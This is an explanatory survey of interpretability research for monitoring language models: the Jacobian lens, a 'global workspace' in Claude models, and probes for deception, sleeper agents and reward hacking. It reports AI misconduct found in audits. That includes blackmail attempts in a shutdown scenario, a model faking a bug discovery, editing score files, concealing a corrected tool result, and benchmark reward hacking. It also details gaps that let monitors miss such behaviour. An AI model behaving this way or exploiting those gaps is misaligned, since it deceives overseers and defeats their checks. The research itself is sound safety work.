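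Kim's result is compatible with the finding that models can lose a middle layer with little damage, because a layer can make many different small contributions without any of them being essential to the next word.

### Choosing a layer

The four-stage account gives developers a rough range of layers for attaching a monitor. The first few layers assemble words and the last 10–15% mostly settle the next token, so a monitor for intentions or plans probably belongs between them. Moving a probe by one layer within that range should usually make little difference, because neighbouring layers are so similar.

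The deletion results are also a reason to monitor the residual stream, which accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, rather than the output of a single layer. If a model can lose a layer and still make most of the same predictions, it may also be able to misbehave without that layer.

Entropy curves are a poor guide to the exact layer of the narrow point. Skean and colleagues found that the best intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the final one by 2–16% on average across 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts. Token identity and text meaning were both harder to read about 40–60% of the way through, and the best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always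 the final one. A similar dip appeared in a model whose entropy hardly changed with depth, so compression alone can't explain it.

Attention offers a better reason than entropy to expect some narrowing. In layers where the first token's vector is huge, many attention heads direct most of their attention to it and copy almost nothing, which researchers call an attention sink. The information gathered at the last position in the early layers may then stay there, with little added until late in the model. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of these sinks varies with the prompt, and attention can still matter halfway through a model, as it does in Gaperon-8B.

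It would also be risky to rely on low dimension to save storage by keeping only the directions along which activations vary most. These studies measured mostly ordinary text, and rare signals contribute very little to the total variation. A signal that appears in one prompt in 10,000 adds only about 1/2,500 as much variance as an equally strong one that appears in half of prompts. The compressed record could lose the rare signal even if that signal fully determined what the model did next.

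## The shared workspace found in the middle layers of Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a small set of directions in the middle layers of Claude models that accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations but determines many answers that depend on an unstated intermediate step. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model has an internal hub, where some components write results in a shared format and many others read them. A monitor at that hub would be more useful if misconduct also had to pass through it.

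*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, takes its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain is a collection of specialised systems working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can read. Neuroscientists often test for this by asking people what they perceived, so the researchers looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

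### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens reads a middle layer by skipping all the layers after it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces those layers with a single matrix that approximates their average effect. If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the final-layer stream changes at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the size of each change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

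J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the model's final matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the method would be the logit lens.

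Averaging over 1,000 unrelated passages removes most of the effects an activation has only in a particular prompt. For example, an activation for "spider" may push the model towards "8" in a question about legs, but the average mainly reflects its general tendency to make the model write "spider".

Including later positions also helps. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) gives the example of a model that reads the name Michael Jordan and retrieves "basketball" long before it has reason to write it. Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation.

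At each layer, the method gives every token in the vocabulary a direction called a J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. The lens therefore works like a set of linear probes, one per token, but without training on labelled examples. Once the matrix has been computed, reading a layer takes one extra multiplication before the usual final step.

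An older method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the J-lens at every depth, but it tends to show the answer rather than the steps leading to it. On six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens. Finding intermediate steps is more useful for monitoring than predicting the next token, which will soon be visible anyway.

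### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V, measured how much of each the activation contained, and swapped the two amounts:

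c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V† is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts even when the vectors are not at right angles, and σ swaps them. Suppose the stream had three numbers, with "spider" as (1, 0, 0) and "ant" as (0, 1, 0). An activation of (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7), with the third number unchanged. When the researchers made the swap at every position in the real model, its answer changed from "8" to "6".

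The method also works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens listed "fight" before the model began the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Patching with vectors made without the lens changed the answer at about the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently did the first addition outside the workspace.

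Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 factual questions with one unstated step. The swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. If the "spider" vector already contained some of "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

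### Testing the workspace against the rest of the activation

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions might do so equally well. To compare them, the researchers first built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split this vector into a workspace part, which a few J-lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The workspace part typically held only 10–15% of the vector's variance.

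In a similar test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The workspace part was even smaller, at 6–7%.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five when naming | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The workspace part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
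| The remainder, with the workspace held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of the 28% still depended on the workspace, as the last row shows. When the researchers changed only the remainder, later layers could still work out the new concept and write it into the workspace. Holding the relevant workspace values at their original level prevented this, and the effect nearly disappeared.

This is good evidence that the workspace carries the intermediate step in questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that nothing else does, because 39% of the workspace swaps on two-step questions failed. Some may have failed because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, and others because the model could also reach the answer another way.

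A hub should also supply the same content to many different operations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the model gave the Chinese answer to each. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, points out that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

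Across 16 types of question, however, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the workspace. The model may compute with small numbers somewhere else, or represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens.

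### How large the workspace is and what reads it

In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace runs from about 38% of the way through the model's layers, where the early noise ends, to about 92%, where next-token prediction becomes dominant.

These boundaries could be products of the lens, so the researchers looked for the first one without it. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. This supports a real change near the start of the band. The end is less certain, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to separate workspace content from preparation for the next token.

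Gurnee and colleagues define the workspace, which they call the J-space, as whatever a small number of J-lens vectors can produce when added together with positive weights. It isn't a separate block of numbers within the stream. The number of vectors has to be small because there are more tokens than dimensions, so all the J-lens vectors together can describe almost any activation. At a typical position, about 25 vectors are active above chance. They never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random vectors would.

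The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model read the word "shark", the list included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a long series of unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were present anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When 80 words shared a category, nearly all of them, including those still unread, were present after the model had read the first few. A monitor that finds "fraud" on the list may therefore be detecting an association with the topic.

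The workspace is compact, but it isn't a bottleneck, because later layers also receive the rest of the activation. Recording twenty-five token names takes about 425 bits, plus space for their weights, which is a tiny fraction of what the residual stream at one position can hold. A log of the workspace would therefore save a lot of storage, but it would leave out most of the activation.

Many components respond strongly to workspace content. Within this band of middle layers, MLPs responded about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction. They showed no similar increase for the output directions of individual neurons. The researchers fed in each direction on its own, so the figure is only a rough guide to what happens in a full activation.

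Some attention heads also specialise in copying workspace content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that did this most and compared the effect with disabling random heads. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for random heads. These heads matter much more for some tasks than for ordinary text. Disabling them changed the predicted next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers planted a concept in the activations and asked the model what it noticed, disabling the heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

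### What bypasses the workspace

The clearest exceptions come from tests on Spanish passages. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace and gave the model several tasks. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence.

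"Spanish" appeared on the lens's list about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can be in the workspace without affecting what the model is doing. A monitor could raise false alarms as a result, since a model may represent "fraud" without acting on it.

A test with line lengths shows how monitoring could also miss a case. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared on the lens's list, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared on the list, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can use information that the lens does not show, then bring it into the workspace when a question requires it.

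The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to write, to see how much work goes on outside the workspace. Even under the strongest version of this ablation, Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar and extracting answers from a text. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

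The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced results that the model would otherwise have had to hold in the workspace. If so, monitoring both the workspace and the text would be useful, because a step missing from one might appear in the other.

Automatic computations can proceed without the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that "a sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might do likewise". This matters for behaviour that training rewards thousands of times, since repetition might make it automatic. The researchers do not regard monitoring the workspace as sufficient, and they cannot predict whether a given task will use it.

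### What the lens found in audits

The researchers tried the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. In the scenario, an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens's list included "leverage" and the fragment "black" as the model read about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The list also included "fake" and "fictional" early on, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as invented.

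The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for about 30 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After this change, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. The result resembles the earlier test in which subtracting a single direction for recognising tests increased the same model's misaligned behaviour.

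Nanda doubts that the ablation isolates an unspoken belief. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently from then on. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model did not attempt blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

Four cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

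| What the model did | Words on the lens's list |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a codebase, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation" and "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | "hiding" and "secret" |
| Had a subagent approve an action and treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud" and "unsafe" |

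During an audit, Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results about Anthropic without explaining why. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading, and considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

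The word lists are easy to interpret when an investigator already knows what the model did, but they do not show how often "fake" or "secret" appears during honest work. In the case of the wrong tool result, "hiding" appeared before the result came back, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private.

One test compared a model organism with a clean model. The organism was first trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally received safety training that only partly corrected it. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of the organism's responses, but almost never in the clean model. This signal was absent on prompts unrelated to coding.

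Some signs of the fault evidently remained in the workspace after practice. However, the words were already common after the model had read the documents and before any reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect what it had read about. The signal still followed the later changes to some extent, growing with reinforcement learning on coding and shrinking with safety training.

The other organism had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score responses during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" for prompts that touched on the biases, questions about the model itself, and unrelated prompts such as an arithmetic question. Neither word appeared in the clean model, and the logit lens found neither in the trained one. Nanda was impressed but warned that training an organism on one narrow subject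 may make it represent that subject everywhere. A real hidden aim might be less conspicuous. Trained probes have also detected faults of these kinds.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor, which assessed 18 claims about six transcripts. They compared the lens with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a more resource-intensive tool that describes an activation in prose and checks the description by using it to rebuild the activation. The lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts. It scored 4.5 out of 10 on a transcript about reward hacking, where the NLA scored 10.0, and 6.0 on one where the model unexpectedly answered in Russian, where the NLA scored 9.9. The comparison favoured the NLA because the correct answers came from its own earlier findings.

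A score is more practical than a list for continuous monitoring. To detect when Opus 4.6 recognises a test, the researchers built a score that compares the words "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated words. Measured against the autoencoder's labels, the score had an AUROC of 0.853. The autoencoder had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions, so a monitor with this AUROC would probably raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, significantly on eight.

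### How far a model can control its workspace

A monitor on the workspace is less reliable if the model can control what is in it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and "orange" ranked first in the lens's list in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Larger models generally did better at such tasks.

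Suppression was less successful, and its effect depended on the wording of the instruction. Mentioning a concept put it in the workspace in most trials, and telling the model not to think about it did so about as often. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below the level from a mention alone, but not to zero.

In a related test with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its own failure, but acknowledge that the instruction itself may have caused them to appear.

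Holding one thing in the workspace can interfere with holding another. When the model had to concentrate on a concept and solve an arithmetic problem while copying, the answer to the problem appeared in 72% of trials, down from 95% when it had only the problem. Two unrelated concepts interfered with each other much less.

An instruction also seems to change the workspace without changing the rest of the activation in the same way. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose on the lens's list. They also trained a probe to detect Python code and removed the part of the probe that lay in the workspace. The instruction barely changed this probe's reading, whereas real Python code changed it by several standard deviations. A probe outside the workspace might therefore detect some attempts to fill the workspace with misleading content.

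Training can change the workspace's contents more permanently. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied Anthropic's written principles, not on the tasks themselves. In a later test where an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in the workspace. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25.

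On a second benchmark, about deceptive instructions, removing such words reversed only part of the improvement. The first result supports the claim that the workspace influences behaviour. It also means that training a model on what it would say can change what a workspace monitor reads, which could make monitoring better or worse.

### What the lens may miss

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension by having Claude write passages that stop just before a chosen word, then averaging the activations at the end of those passages. This "template lens" covered about 12,700 words and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate steps, and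 someone has to choose the words in advance.

Even a complete list of words would leave out how they relate. A list containing "user", "agent" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom, or whether the model is considering deception or warning against it. Some lists also make no sense to the researchers, who cannot tell whether they are noise or content the researchers fail to recognise.

The averaging is another source of error. Nanda calls it a crude method that will give noisy directions even for concepts it can find, and expects the noise to do more harm when researchers change activations than when they only read them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (August 2026), a mathematical study of the lens, found that a few pairs of positions account for much of the Jacobians' size. In some of these pairs, the two positions are close together in the text, and others involve positions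 that stand out across the passage. The study treats the Jacobians from all other pairs as noise and proposes building the lens from only the largest Jacobians.

The first third of the network may also look empty because of an error in the lens. Early layers are far from the output, and a single average matrix may describe the path between them badly. The blended country names suggest that something changes about 38% of the way through the network, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether earlier layers hold reportable content in another form.

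### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark and see close parallels with the brain, including that only a small share of information enters the workspace and that other processes use this information widely.

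In their first draft, the two neuroscientists also questioned two of the parallels. In the brain, content enters the workspace abruptly and competes with other content, but the original experiments had not shown this in Claude. The limit of about 25 concepts also seemed high compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. Anthropic's later tests, including the blended names and word lists, partly answered both points. The neuroscientists still consider it unclear whether Claude's limits resemble human ones.

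They also describe a difference that matters more for monitoring. Their theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, while in Claude the same units carry workspace content and everything else, so an engineer can't isolate the workspace by reading from particular components. The brain's workspace also depends on signals that circulate in loops, and a single run of a standard transformer has no such loops.

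Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether the workspace helps connect separated events. Anthropic tried a version in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, and varied the number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the workspace content impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the idea that simple associations can bypass the workspace. Anthropic states that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences.

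Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. They used 25 passages to build it, since the original study had found that even ten work almost as well as 1,000. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results varied:

- Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well.
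- Tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded.
- In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related to separate the two steps.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

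The boundaries of the workspace were also less clear in Qwen, where the middle layers seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports that a model's ability to name a planted concept increased smoothly as more of the activation was counted as workspace. This is another reason to treat the edge of the workspace as the researcher's choice.

Qwen's vocabulary includes some single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous text, such as puns and lines of poetry, the lens listed tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence". Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls the result preliminary, since subtracting a direction can also damage a model in other ways. If the result holds up, the workspace may contain signs of which procedure a model is about to run, as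 well as the concepts it is using, but a lens limited to English words could miss these signs.

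## Probes for deception and cheating

The Jacobian lens returned lists of words for model organisms trained to cheat, and someone then had to interpret the lists. A probe for dishonesty returns a score instead, but researchers need examples in which they know a model was being dishonest to train one. Most doubts about these probes concern those examples.

### Two early results

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried probes on "sleeper agents", including the model mentioned earlier that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. They built one probe from two short texts in which the assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the residual stream activations at the last token in the middle layer and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. Before the model had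 written anything, the resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the flaws from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

The two texts contain nothing about code or dates, so the probe can't have learned the trigger from them. The probe also seems to detect what the model is about to do rather than the year. On questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, its scores for 2023 and 2024 were about the same.

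Other results suggest that almost any probe would have done well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions from factual questions with obvious answers reached up to 0.987. The researchers found that about 45% of the way through the layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would trigger the flaws, which explains these scores. They suspect that the backdoor training may have made this signal unusually prominent, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal.

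Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took a broader approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the method and an attempt to reproduce it at AISI. The training data pairs factual statements with system prompts that encourage either honesty or deception, and the probe learns to tell the two apart from a single layer of the residual stream. To judge a new answer of N tokens, it averages its scores over the whole answer:

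score = (1/N) × [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·h_N + b)]

The threshold is the score that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers exceed. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at this threshold.

Cooney and colleagues could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all individual token scores from the harmless answers, whereas the paper describes averaging the scores within each answer first. With the threshold set as the paper describes, recall on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

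The tests may also have been easy. The probe was trained on prompts that encouraged the model to deceive, and the tests included role-play and a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot that has acted on an illegal tip. A probe that detected only whether the model was playing a dishonest character could have done well on both.

### The labelling problem

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to find out whether a deception detector works. It defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. A false statement isn't enough to show strategic deception, because the label also depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and neither can be observed directly.

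Some deception involves no strategy. A stick insect fools predators with its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs is reasoning about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that many AI model organisms are closer to the opossum, including one trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. They raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents. A probe that detects a trained reflex may not detect a plan to deceive, or vice versa.

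It can be hard to tell whether a model is hiding information on purpose or has acquired a habit. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues think a habit of writing harshly about some people is the more likely explanation in such a narrow setting, but the transcripts alone aren't enough to tell.

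Role-play causes a different problem. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents after a security incident. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

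A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The sentence "I am Qwen" may therefore be a sincere mistake in one conversation and acting in another, although a researcher who knows the truth might label both as lies.

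If the labels mix these cases together, a probe can score well by learning whatever the "dishonest" examples have in common, which might be a subject (such as spies or insider trading), the style of fiction, or the tense tone of a character under pressure.

One way around the problem is to label a transcript as deceptive only if the model states its intention in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but point out that it counts all unstated deception as honest. Suppose a model deceives someone in 100 transcripts and writes down its intention in 60 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 100 and appear to make 40 false alarms. A detector that only recognised phrases like "I'll mislead them" would get a perfect score, even though it adds nothing to reading the text.

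Another option is to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever the motive. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes. Observers can work out an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming drives such as hunger, but they are usually unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

Smith and colleagues also question whether different routes to the same misconduct will produce a common pattern, as the case for handoffs assumes. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, because its search for good moves finds them, without having any internal component for them. Deception could likewise be a regularity in a model's behavior, with no single signal for a probe to detect.

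### FAR.AI's case for lie detectors

The research organisation FAR.AI is more optimistic. Its *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) defines a lie detector as any method that classifies whether a statement is a lie for the model in question. The main purpose of such a detector is to make safety tests trustworthy. If a misaligned model deceives its testers, its developers may release it without knowing about the problem, but a reliable lie detector would let them find the fault and try again.

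FAR.AI accepts that a model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. But it argues that a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it probably needs a strong, consistent internal representation of both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. This is plausible for a long deception across many situations, but less so for a single false answer.

FAR.AI built a model organism to show why reading text may not be enough. The model used the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and convincingly denied having this goal unless the questioner gave a password. A monitor that only asked questions would receive the denial, but a probe might detect that the model internally represented the denial as false.

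A working lie detector could also check statements that the model did not choose to make. A tester could ask the model whether it had answered as the user would want if fully informed, insert "yes" as the model's reply, and see whether the detector flags it as a lie. FAR.AI does not know whether this is practical.

The first open problems the post lists are validation and generalisation. A language model used as a monitor applies broad knowledge to unfamiliar cases, but a linear probe relies only on what it learned from its training examples. The post calls for much larger and more varied datasets, and for methods that go beyond linear probes. It also calls for AI companies to say whether speed, accuracy or the false positive rate matters most to them, because outside researchers are partly guessing. FAR.AI reports in *The Deception Problem* that using a detector during training can teach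 a model to justify its cheating.

In February 2026, FAR.AI asked about 25 researchers what a good study of deception detection should include. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that it must explain how it established the ground truth. They also wanted evidence that a method works outside its training distribution. A discussion group on datasets gave poor ratings to transcripts in which a model follows an instruction to deceive, the kind of data that much earlier work relied on. The group's favourite proposal was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch it.

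### Testing probes on models with known beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples by training 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They kept only training examples in which the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. One organism believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. This belief affected its output even when nobody had asked about gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée".

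This is better evidence than most earlier organisms offer. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of them and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Self-reports from Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many of these organisms, were unreliable. It falsely confessed to four behaviours it had not been trained to show, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. The labels in another common test were also doubtful. When the researchers had a model check the answers that the test treats as correct, it disagreed with them in 34% of the examples marked as lies.

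They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe averages its score over the answer, as described above.
- A new probe reads the token where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the follow-up question "Did you lie?"
- A classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement and looks for patterns in how strongly the model prefers each answer.
- A language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the chain of thought and the answer and judges whether the model lied.

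The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance. The table gives medians for the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
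| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe lost most of its practical value on trained lies, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still carried some information about which answers were lies. The threshold, set on ordinary harmless answers, was evidently in the wrong place. If the probe flagged 1% of honest answers, for example, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5% of lies. A developer would need examples of the new kind of lie to correct the threshold.

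Training only partly explains the probes' poor results. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the same secret about gender through a system prompt, the Apollo probe still scored at chance, so it failed on this style of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained version probably came from the fine-tuning.

The judge reading the chain of thought did best on trained lies, at 0.82. But the test favoured it, because the researchers had selected examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief. The result shows that probes failed to recover beliefs stated openly in the reasoning, but not how either method would do if the reasoning didn't reveal them.

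Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors performed better on prompted lies when the model they examined was more capable. More varied training data did not reliably help the Apollo probe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one of the two Qwen models but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the other, though the models are closely related. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other evidence.

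### Detecting reward hacking

Cheating on a task may be easier to label than lying, since an agent that copies an answer key leaves a record. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks.

That range reflects a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution word for word after being told to solve the problem, but also recognising a test and reasoning about its hidden checks. An honest agent might also recognise a test or reason about its checks. A probe trained with this definition could partly be detecting test awareness, which would be useful for other reasons, but test awareness is not the same as cheating.

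The researchers found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represents, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computer chips to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to recover it later.

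These passages show that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, not just to a quirk of the code examples. They also show how the probe could raise false alarms, because both passages describe cheating by someone else. An agent honestly repairing a flawed test may have to think about the same idea.

Goodfire reports that its probes detect the signal "quite effectively", catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and generalise well beyond their training data. Its summary doesn't give the probes' layer, error rates or cost, or name any tasks on which they fail. This makes the generalisation claim hard to compare with the AISI results, where probes also did well until the kind of lie changed.

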